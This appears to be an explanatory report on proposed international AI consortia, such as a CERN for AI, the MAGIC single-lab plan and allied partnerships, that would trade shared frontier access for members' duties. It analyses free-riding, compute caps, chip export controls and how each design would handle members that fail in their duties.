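# Proposed International AI Consortia That Offer Members Shared Frontier Access

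## What is a shared-access AI consortium?

A shared-access AI consortium is a body through which several states get frontier AI, the chips to run it, or income from it, on agreed terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers, companies and officials have proposed many such bodies, most since 2023. Some would imitate CERN, the European laboratory whose member states jointly fund particle physics research. Others would have states work in a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, though each proposal defines it slightly differently. Other plans would create an agency to inspect data centres and control the supply of chips, or funds to spread AI companies' profits across the world.

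Under most of these plans, a state receives something it could not easily get alone and in return takes on duties, such as admitting inspectors or refusing to sell chips to certain buyers. A state that takes the benefits but neglects the duties is shirking, and a consortium that cannot discourage shirking has little power over its members.

### Why a few firms and states hold the frontier

The main reason to form a consortium is the cost of hardware. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, used 200,000 specialised chips, had hardware costing about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. If recent growth continued, the leading system of 2030 would use two million chips and cost $200 billion. The research group Epoch AI put the whole industry's capital spending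 on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, more than most governments spend in total.

Private companies, most of them American, do most of this spending. Industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index chapter *Research and Development* (2026). The United States produced 59 notable models and China produced 35. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Of the AI computing power added since 2022, 72% is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and less than a fifth is in all other countries combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

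A rich country that starts late cannot enter frontier AI with money alone, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and new factories take years to build. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) concluded that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. This matters for a consortium because whoever controls the scarce supply can grant it to some states and refuse it to others.

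Other states want a share partly for the economic gains and partly because they fear dependence. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced models, less than two weeks after the company had extended one of them to partners in fifteen countries. The government later lifted the order. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) presents the episode as a reminder that much of the world has frontier AI only as long as the US government allows it. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts over 60 countries that have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed one with their own dedicated computing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China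 alone, but that together middle powers can keep some real choice over their technology.

Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the suggestion that Europe should pay "pretty much anything" for the latest American models. This disagreement about the value of access matters for every consortium design, because a state that places little value on frontier access will accept few duties to obtain it.

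### What a consortium can share and what it can ask

A consortium can share money, chips and computing, or the use of models. These differ most in how easily the giver can take them back.

The benefits a consortium could share differ in how easily they can be withdrawn. Members can use a model through an API, which sends their requests to a model on its owner's computers, but the owner can end that service at any moment. A consortium could instead give members the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run it, so nobody can withdraw it later, although it loses value as newer models appear. Similarly, a member that rents computing in a foreign data centre can lose it overnight, while a member with chips on its own soil keeps them and loses only repairs and replacements. Money, such as a yearly payment out of AI profits, can be cut off before the next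 payment. That loss might hurt a poor state badly and hardly affect a rich one, and money doesn't protect either from being cut off from the technology itself.

Sharing models, unlike sharing money, can also spread dangerous capabilities. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to states that commercial developers serve badly. They pointed out that the same general-purpose system may help both a hospital and a weapons programme. They also doubted how much access alone would help societies that lack the infrastructure and training to use it. Still, they suggested that membership could be an incentive for states to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They called this idea speculative, but many later proposals depend on it.

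In return, a consortium can ask for four kinds of duty.

- **Paying.** Members contribute money, staff, electricity or computing. The others can easily see whether a contribution has arrived.
- **Accepting inspection.** Members let outsiders check what they do with their computers, including whether they have kept any promise not to train rival systems. Ho and colleagues describe a range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to the inspection of large data centres. States may fear that inspectors will carry secrets to their rivals.
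- **Controlling exports.** Members refuse to sell chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing or models to certain buyers. This duty falls unevenly. It costs most to chokepoint states, whose firms supply a part of the chip supply chain that others cannot soon replace, such as Taiwan, and almost nothing to a state that has no such goods to sell.
- **Enforcing rules on others.** Members punish states that break the rules, for example by closing their markets to AI from a country that has failed inspection. The punisher loses trade and may face retaliation.

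### Free-riding, with ten states

Enforcement is the duty that states have most reason to leave to others. Suppose that ten equal states would all be safer under a rule against training very large models without inspection. Each state that helps enforce the rule by punishing violators adds 1 unit of safety for all ten states, including itself, but loses 3 units through lost trade and retaliation. If all ten enforce the rule, each gains 10 units and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. If none does, each gains nothing, so every state would rather have all ten enforce the rule than none.

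If the other nine states enforce the rule, a state that joins them ends with 7 units, while one that stays out ends with 9. The same holds however many others take part, because staying out always saves 3 units and loses only 1. If all ten governments reason this way, none enforces the rule and all end with zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines this kind of problem as one in which each member's incentive not to contribute endangers the group's efficient production of a good. It describes two forms of the problem, one in which nobody produces the good and another in which some do while others ride free on their efforts.

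The economist William Nordhaus studied the same difficulty in climate policy, where the outcome is slightly less bleak because countries can contribute a little instead of all or nothing. In a simple model from his *Climate Clubs* (2015), each country cuts emissions only as far as its own share of the damage justifies. With ten equal countries, that share is a tenth, so each sets a carbon price at 10% of the efficient level. Voluntary coalitions help very little. A larger coalition requires more of each member, which makes leaving more attractive, so only groups of two or three countries are stable in this model. Ten countries would end up in five pairs, with a carbon price at a fifth of the efficient level.

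A benefit reserved for contributors can change a state's choice. Suppose the ten states also run a consortium that gives frontier access only to those that enforce the rule, and that this access is worth 4 units to each member after its dues. The table shows what one state ends up with, depending on how many of the others enforce.

| Other states enforcing | It enforces, no reserved benefit | It shirks | It enforces and gets access worth 4 |
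|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

In every row, shirking beats enforcing without a reward by 2 units, and enforcing with access beats shirking by 2. In general, if a state loses *c* by enforcing, gains *b* directly from its own effort, and receives a reserved benefit worth *B*, it will enforce out of self-interest when *B* is greater than *c* − *b*. Here *B* must exceed 3 − 1 = 2. The safety that everyone enjoys cannot provide this incentive, because a shirker enjoys it too.

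The economist Mancur Olson made this point about groups in general in 1965. His encyclopedia entry "collective action" (Olson 2008) uses the name "selective incentives" for rewards and penalties that depend on what a member does. For example, a trade union that offers its members cheaper insurance gives workers a reason to join even though everybody gets the wage rise it wins. Economists use the term "club good" for a good that many people can enjoy at once but from which a supplier can exclude people, such as a theatre performance. Access to a model through an API is close to a club good, except that each user takes up computing power. Model weights stop being excludable once a copy is outside the supplier's control. A penalty can replace the reward. Nordhaus proposed a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside a climate club, and calculated that even a fairly low tariff would bring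 most countries in as long as the agreed carbon price was no higher than $50 a ton.

The result in the last column could fail for two reasons. First, the value *B* is only the difference between what a member gets and what it could get outside, so it can be much smaller than the value of AI itself. Winter-Levy and the two Carnegie co-authors call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". If a free model does nearly the same work, a state that loses its access loses little and has little reason not to shirk. Second, somebody has to exclude the shirkers. A supplier that cuts one off loses a customer and perhaps an ally, while all the members share the gain in discipline, so each may again prefer to leave the task to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that penalties in general replace one free-rider problem with another, though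 usually a more tolerable one.

### The nuclear template and the calls of 2023

Many of the proposals borrow from the rules for nuclear energy, which have paired a benefit with a duty for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its Statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, thought the agency unique among international organisations, first because it combined these two functions. Its inspectors check nuclear sites and report to a Board of 35 states, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, and the Council can impose sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the agency cannot impose sanctions itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty,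 in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, meaning reporting, monitoring and inspection. The treaty promises them cooperation in peaceful nuclear technology. It also forbids its parties to supply these states with nuclear material, or the special equipment for producing it, unless the material is under safeguards, so a state that wants to import reactor fuel has a reason to admit inspectors.

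Calls for an AI version spread quickly in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far beyond human ability. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests. They also mentioned a joint project, set up by major governments, that existing developers could join. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of a watchdog in June, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). His *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered in July at the Council's first debate on AI, welcomed calls from member states for a new UN body and named the IAEA as one possible model, alongside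 the agencies for civil aviation and climate science.

Within weeks, critics objected to the nuclear comparison. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs rare materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is essentially software with countless ordinary uses. Guterres conceded part of this when he told the Council that AI tools can move around the world almost without trace. The objection is strong against policing copies of finished models, but weaker against controlling the training of new frontier models, which still requires hundreds of thousands of chips and power on the scale of a city's supply. Ho and colleagues had already suggested that this dependence would make large projects easier to track. Many later designs therefore called for inspections in data centres and conditions on chip sales.

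To show that a consortium could hold its members to their commitments, a proposal must explain what a member would lose by breaking them, who would decide that it had done so, and who would order the penalty. The loss depends on whether the consortium can still withdraw what it has given and how well the member could manage without it. Under the nuclear rules, a board of states decides whether a state has broken its commitments and the Security Council decides the punishment, which any of its five permanent members can block. In June 2026, by contrast, a single government ended foreign access to the leading American models by its own order.

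## What would a CERN for AI ask of its members?

"CERN for AI" refers to several different designs. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised one in July 2024 while seeking a second term. The Commission has since built a network of research grants under that name. Other people use the phrase for a partnership of mid-sized powers that would train its own frontier models, or for a merger of the leading AI projects. Nearly all these designs would require members to pay. They differ in what else they require, and most include little about members that fail to meet their obligations.

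### How the original CERN treats its members

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, asks its members for little except money. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state pays a share of the budget based on its average national income over three years, and each has one vote in the governing Council. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment that earlier members have already bought. CERN has no power to inspect its members. Members are supposed to help scientists and information move between countries, but a state may withhold anything whose release it considers contrary to its security.

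The Convention contains two penalties. A member loses its vote if its arrears exceed its contributions due for the current and previous years combined, unless two-thirds of all members accept that the failure to pay was beyond its control. A member that fails to fulfil its obligations can also be expelled by the same majority. No single state can block an expulsion, whereas any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions for a nuclear violation. Expelling a member is also easier on paper than admitting one, which requires unanimity.

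CERN may do no military work and must publish its findings or make them generally available. A state expelled from CERN would lose its say in the laboratory's programme but could still read the results. An AI laboratory that followed the publication rule would give its models to members and outsiders alike, so members would have little to lose by failing in their duties. Designs that use access as a reward therefore have to abandon CERN's founding principle of open publication.

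Russia was never a member of CERN, so CERN's break with it did not test the expulsion clause. Russia had been an observer since 1991 and took part through cooperation agreements, the last of which began on 1 December 2019, according to CERN's *Russian Federation* page. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. That June, the CERN Council announced that it intended to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024. Such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. The Council made the final decision in December 2023, and CERN (2023) added that Russian nationals with scientific posts elsewhere could continue. Cooperation with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024, except with one nuclear-physics laboratory, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight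 for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

CERN ended its cooperation with Russia 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine. That delay may be tolerable in particle physics, where experiments run for decades, but a state that kept its access to a frontier AI laboratory for that long could receive several generations of models. The CERN Council was also responding to a war. Governments will evidently use scientific access as a sanction, but the case is little evidence of how they would treat a member that had only failed to pay its dues or broken a promise to the laboratory.

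### A European laboratory with two classes of member

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a laboratory that would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable, scale promising methods up into advanced systems, and develop applications and hardware. The laboratory would cost an estimated €30 to 35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. AI chips last about four years on average, so much of that spending would soon have to be repeated. Most of the money would come up front from the EU, member governments and private partners. The laboratory would earn the rest by licensing models, renting out spare computing capacity and running programmes that companies help to fund.

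The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, together with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes and access to the models that need the tightest security. Partial members would be confined to less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would pay, but full members would pay substantially more. Both would also have to meet criteria set in advance. These might include respect for democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with a stricter standard for full members.

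Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that an existing member should act as an applicant's "champion" and handle the admission talks before all the members vote. They borrow this method from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact. Strategic decisions, including the policy on expansion, could require supermajorities of both the full members and the founders. The founders would negotiate the exact threshold.

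The membership chapter also sets out escalating penalties, which CERN's Convention lacks. A misbehaving member could temporarily lose its vote, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership. Expulsion would be for serious breaches, such as passing technology to outsiders without permission or deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. The second penalty would in effect turn a full member into a partial one, though the chapter has no procedure for demotion. It also leaves open who would investigate a suspected breach and what majority could impose a penalty. If expulsion counted as a strategic decision, and so required a double supermajority, a few founders could protect one of their own, even though the chapter cites Russia's veto at the United Nations as the kind of arrangement to avoid.

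Some of the benefits would be hard to take back. Partial members would mostly receive cloud products, which the laboratory could switch off. But under the plan, the laboratory would also license its closed models to trusted companies, which would run them for customers. A company normally needs a model's weights to run it, so once a licence ended, the laboratory would depend on contracts and courts to stop the company from using the model. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could also join particular programmes under strict security rules. Each arrangement may be sensible by itself, but together they reduce what a state would lose by being outside.

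To help choose a legal form, the think tank commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing institutions. The comparison recommended a Joint Undertaking, a separate body that the EU can create for its research programmes under Article 187 of one of its two main treaties. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, set its own pay and admit countries outside the EU. It can also be set up quickly. EuroHPC, the EU's Joint Undertaking for supercomputing, was working ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation on CERN's model would take years. But EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring rules and had reached only 36 staff by the end of 2023.

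The plan overstates how firmly CERN binds its members. Petropoulos and colleagues want long-term funding and cite CERN, whose members they say commit for at least seven years. But Article XII of the CERN Convention counts those seven years from the Convention's entry into force in 1954. Read literally, it has let members leave since 1961 with little more than a year's notice, subject to any minimum period agreed for a particular programme. A laboratory that must replace €25 billion of data centres every few years would need a firmer commitment.

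### Access in proportion to contribution

The European plan is mainly about trustworthy research, whereas *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is mainly about sovereignty. It addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and computing but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can rent American or Chinese models and become dependent, or limit its use of them and fall behind. The blueprint proposes that these countries jointly build frontier models, with a few core facilities and computing spread among the members.

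Members' companies would get guaranteed, cheap access to the models and could build their own products on them. In return, governments would contribute money, computing, data or staff. A note to the blueprint suggests that licensing rights and access could be "scaled accordingly", so a state that halved its contribution would get less without a tribunal having to rule on it. This rule covers only contributions. The blueprint has no clause on breach or expulsion, and it does not call for members to admit inspectors or control exports.

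Whether the rule would work also depends on how the partnership distributes its models. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders choose between licensing them, running them centrally for members and releasing them openly, but assume licensing for illustration. Central operation would make access easy to scale up or down, while open release would give everyone the same access whatever they had paid. Abecassis and colleagues also expect members with different strategic interests to struggle to agree on withholding technology from the rest of the world, which they count as an advantage. The same disagreements would make it hard to withhold technology from a member in arrears, particularly one with allies in the partnership.

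The threat of reduced access means little unless the models are good. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. It considers it unlikely that members can match American spending and proposes betting on better methods. It cites DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, so the partnership might recruit from this group but could not count on all of them.

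Even a successful partnership would in practice depend on American-designed chips, so Washington could put pressure on the whole partnership at once. The blueprint acknowledges this dependence in its notes, where it assumes continued access to the hardware. It argues that the project would be worth having even if it never reached the frontier, because it would train people, collect data and build infrastructure. But it concedes that only frontier-level models would free members from the choice between dependence and weakness.

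### Commitments in small steps

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a much larger merger in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Companies and countries would pool their efforts in a single civilian project that would eventually lead the world in AI. It would begin with chips and data centres secure enough to keep model weights from the most capable thieves. Members would then share safety research and agree on a plan for scaling, and only after that combine their computing power and trade secrets to build systems well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute the benefits around the world, mostly through remote access and weaker versions of the models.

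The United States would have to join early, and Brundage would like it to lead. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) matter for security, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands for the chip supply chain. Brundage also wants some kind of partnership with the EU, and thinks the question of China cannot wait for long. Countries that hesitate could begin with something like observer status.

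No government would hand over its best technology at the start, so Brundage suggests two ways to build trust. The first is for members to take turns making larger commitments. Company A commits 1% of its computing, company B does the same, then A raises its share to 3%, and they continue in this way. If either fails to match the other's last step, the other withholds its next one, so neither can lose more than one instalment. The second is an assurance contract, under which promises bind only once enough parties have made them.

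In the ten-state example from the previous section, a state that enforces a rule gives up 3 units and provides 1 unit to every state, including itself. If such a contract takes effect only when all ten have signed, a state gets 7 units by signing when the others do, and nothing by refusing. If eight signatures are enough, a state that expects eight others to sign does better by staying out, with 8 units instead of 6. Even after all ten sign, each could gain 2 units by breaking the agreement, so the contract gets the project started but doesn't ensure that members comply afterwards.

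Brundage considers the risk that a country or company with its own secret project might join in bad faith and use its vote to slow the joint project while it catches up. He suggests having randomly chosen citizens, who would have no such stake, make some of the decisions. Dividing the project's technical secrets among separate teams would limit what any one defector could take. This would address a weakness in proceeding by turns, because a member can stop contributing computing at any time, but an algorithm it has already learned can't be taken back. However, Brundage worries that too much secrecy inside the project would destroy outsiders' trust in it. The proposal contains no procedure for expelling a member, and Brundage presents it as a sketch for others to improve.

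### Spreading access without spreading danger

Ho and colleagues, whose Frontier AI Collaborative appeared in the previous section, were more doubtful about their own designs. The Collaborative would be more like Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, than like CERN. It could pool money from member states and development programmes, contract with AI companies for suitable models, offer them at fair prices, and pay for the training and infrastructure needed to use them. Many members would therefore pay little, and the Collaborative could ask them for restraint instead.

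The difficulty is that models can leak. Someone with only API access can collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them, and a thief may be able to copy the weights from the system that serves users. The risk grows if the Collaborative uses its models to protect the world, for instance by repairing flaws in critical infrastructure, because a model capable of that would also be unusually dangerous if misused. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting the movement of weights, and either excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends or admitting only states that take part in a wider system of rules.

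Exclusion keeps dangerous models away from the states that others trust least, but it also gives up any chance of securing their restraint in exchange for access. Conditional membership keeps that chance but accepts more risk. The paper leaves open whether anyone can strike this balance, and whether a Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development spending would.

Its AI Safety Project is closer to CERN. Leading researchers would work together on making AI reliable and hard to misuse, with large computing resources and access to companies' models by agreement. Safety findings would be public, while members might jointly own commercially valuable by-products or license them cheaply. The companies would have the main duty, which is to let outsiders study their most valuable property. Ho and colleagues thought that this access might be difficult to negotiate, and that the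 project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. They found a partial solution to the access problem, since researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an API, and those who study its inner workings need the weights but can often use an older model.

### No power over other people's training runs

A shared laboratory can withhold its own models from a state, but it cannot stop OpenAI or a Chinese company from training a more dangerous one. Neither the European plan nor the Oxford blueprint would give the new body authority over anyone else's data centres, and Article 187 supports research programmes rather than policing. Creating a well-funded new developer therefore brings a binding limit on dangerous training no closer, and may add another competitor.

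The natural reply is that these laboratories have a different purpose. Petropoulos and colleagues want trustworthy AI and a stronger European economy, and Abecassis and colleagues want states to have a model that no foreign government can switch off. A laboratory could achieve either goal without governing anyone else. The light duties even make membership more attractive, because a government can agree to a financial contribution far more easily than to foreign inspectors.

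This reply helps Brundage less, because his project needs a long lead over its rivals so that it can slow down when safety requires it. Many smaller AI projects would continue outside it, but a rival at the frontier would shorten that lead. Brundage accepts that in the early years there might be no law against such a rival, and that members would have to rely on surveillance and espionage to follow its progress. Other proposals try to close this gap. MAGIC would combine a single worldwide AGI project with a ban on comparable training elsewhere, and Haydn Belfield would pair a US-led allied partnership with separate bodies for chip controls and inspection.

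Designs that borrow CERN's name or methods usually reward members for paying. A laboratory would encourage states to enforce rules on others only if its members made access depend on that enforcement. Ho and colleagues come nearest to this condition when they suggest that states should have to accept wider rules before they join.

### Money and legal footing in late 2026

The Commission's version is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. It began in November 2025 as a virtual institute linking existing centres, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) described it in June as still in its pilot phase. Its legal basis is in the EU's existing research and digital programmes, and the core of its funding is €107 million in grant calls, about a three-hundredth of what the Centre for Future Generations thinks necessary. RAISE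 gives grants to researchers rather than membership to states, so it hardly faces the problem of members failing to contribute their share.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* objects that a network cannot manage the large training runs that frontier models need, and that a full laboratory would need far more money, sooner than the EU's next long-term budget could provide it. The think tank's *RAISE the bar* calls for RAISE to be independent of the Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking.

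Other European schemes supply parts of such a laboratory. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition, run with EuroHPC, that will fund one project to train a frontier model. In July the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). A Joint Undertaking supports the competition, but neither scheme creates an organisation whose member states have votes and duties.

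On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), the closest project yet to the Oxford blueprint. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private effort to advance "sovereign" European research. Seven countries are behind the non-profit laboratory, which will combine public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

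EFAI has pledges but not yet a working laboratory, and none of the larger proposals has even pledges. The Oxford blueprint projects that a single leading computing cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027, roughly ten times EFAI's initial funding. A laboratory with EFAI's funding could do useful research and might find cheaper methods. Unless it finds them, its members will still depend on foreign companies for the best models and would give up little by losing their place in it.

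## What would a single worldwide AGI project ask of its members?

A laboratory modeled on CERN cannot stop anyone else from training a more dangerous system. Some proposals would therefore put the most advanced AI development into one international project and have member states forbid it everywhere else. Besides contributing money, a member government would have to stop its own companies and armed forces from competing, let other states check that it had done so, and help keep chips away from states that refused.

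### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of computing. They suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs during training. Leading experts would work in a single facility with no internet connection, and those who leaked secrets could go to prison. They mentioned Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

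MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and only then slowly build more capable ones. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

Each signatory would order the cloud companies on its territory to block any training run above the limit. Signatories would also verify one another's enforcement, which might require physical access to data centres. They would track advanced chips and restrict their export to keep the ban working as chips became cheaper.

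In return, signatories would share in MAGIC's scientific results, such as new medical treatments, and later in the profits from general-purpose systems. Poorer states would gain some influence over a technology that a few companies now control. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many members as possible, because any state outside the treaty could host a forbidden training run. But they accept that security concerns might limit who could take part in the research, so a state might enforce the ban without having access to the one laboratory exempt from it. They still expect such states to join for the economic benefits and greater global safety, though states that stayed out would benefit from the added safety too.

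### How many chips the limit allows

The plan relies on cloud companies because they served almost all AI developers in 2023 and already measured each customer's computing use. Cloud monitoring is a weak check on a developer that owns its data centres, as xAI does, and no check on a secret military programme.

States would need inspectors who could notice the misuse of a cluster of roughly 1,000 leading AI chips, 200 times smaller than the largest cluster of early 2025. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run on 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. A cluster of 200,000, the number of chips in xAI's Colossus, would take about three and a half hours.

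The limit would also have to fall, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. By a common estimate, the computing required falls by about two-thirds each year. After three years, a run of roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP could match what once took 10^24, and 37 of those chips could complete it in a month. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban, and the signatories would have to find ever smaller clusters.

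### One clause for states that break the rules

The paper's only provision on shirking is that members would impose export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment, both against states that had not signed and against "non-compliant signatory countries".

This penalty would hurt a state that imports all its chips and has few in stock. But a government that planned to cheat could stock up first. With 100,000 H100s in its data centres, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, about a month after the others cut it off. Losing new supplies would weaken it only over the following years, as its chips wore out or became obsolete. The United States would be especially hard to punish because American companies design most of the chips, although Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold manufacturing and equipment.

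Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would decide that a signatory was non-compliant, what majority that decision would need, or how the state could regain its standing. Their proposal also has no way to take back what a state has already received. A member that had learned how to make a new cancer drug would still know how after breaking the ban. MAGIC could withhold later results, stop sharing profits, or cut off access to a "compute bank", a pool of computing power that members could use remotely. The paper mentions the compute bank as an option, but proposes none of these measures as a penalty.

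Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address political feasibility or the detailed rules needed to enforce the ban. They imagine the United States and a few other countries adopting national bans first and then building a treaty on them. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry had a safer substitute for those chemicals, but the MAGIC paper concedes that it has little empirical evidence for the safer kinds of AI that would replace today's models.

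### Later drafts

The draft treaty that Miotti wrote soon afterwards, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), contains a broader ban than MAGIC's. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. GPT-4, released earlier that year, had taken roughly twenty times that much computing by Epoch AI's estimate, so governments that signed would have had to shut down a product already in daily use.

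The treaty's enforcement provisions are much weaker and specify no penalty. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith about inspections and a future agency. They would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action. They would try to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A state could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

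Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), written for Britain's AI summit that November, puts more pressure on states. Signatories, rather than inspectors, would bear the burden of proving compliance. States that stayed out would face export controls and sanctions, while those that joined would get technical expertise from MAGIC. Regular drills would test whether governments could quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model already in use. Miotti envisaged most of the major AI powers signing within twelve months of the summit. By December 2026, none had adopted such a cap.

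*A Narrow Path*, a later plan from Miotti's group, has three phases. Countries would first adopt measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Finally, they would develop the scientific foundations for more powerful AI under human control. This order gives researchers time, but a government might have to keep its promises for two decades before it saw the largest benefits. The plan's executive summary describes what the international institutions should achieve but doesn't explain how they would judge or punish a member.

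The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, goes further on this point. It would also allow very high-risk AI only in an international joint laboratory, and it suggests a council for the main political decisions, an agency to monitor compliance and a mechanism for settling disputes. These bodies could establish that a state had broken the rules, but other states would still have to be willing to act on the finding.

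### Is a monopoly laboratory any safer?

Miotti's two documents differ on whether the consortium itself may exceed the limit. The draft treaty makes no exception, although its future agency could lift the ban after finding compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. *Taking control* would exempt MAGIC, but MAGIC could develop powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had evidence that they could do so safely.

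Some people who support a cap reject any exemption. They argue that an AI system nobody can control is equally dangerous whoever builds it, and that guards and locked doors will not contain it. They also doubt that there is a sensible place to set the limit, because states will want to exceed any limit that is safe to exceed for their own important projects, and MAGIC should not exceed a limit either if doing so might be catastrophic. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the stricter approach and aims to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence under present conditions, while preserving access to the benefits of other AI.

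The MAGIC papers reply that it matters who builds the system, because a company in a race is under too much competitive pressure to stop. With no competitors, MAGIC could halt whenever it failed to prove that a model was safe, and wait for a breakthrough. This is a good answer to the claim that a monopoly laboratory would be just as dangerous as any other, but a less convincing argument that the laboratory would be safe. Miotti acknowledges that experts do not know how to produce affirmative evidence of safety. The researchers and leaders who would judge that evidence would also gain most from going ahead, and few outsiders could check their reasoning. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists the concentration and abuse of power among the risks of centralising development.

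### The Baruch Plan

Governments debated a similar monopoly eighty years ago. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the US plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activity that might threaten the world's security, license and inspect the rest, and promote the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Baruch was much clearer than the MAGIC papers about how to handle rule-breakers. He wanted the treaty to define violations in advance and set swift and certain punishments for them. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

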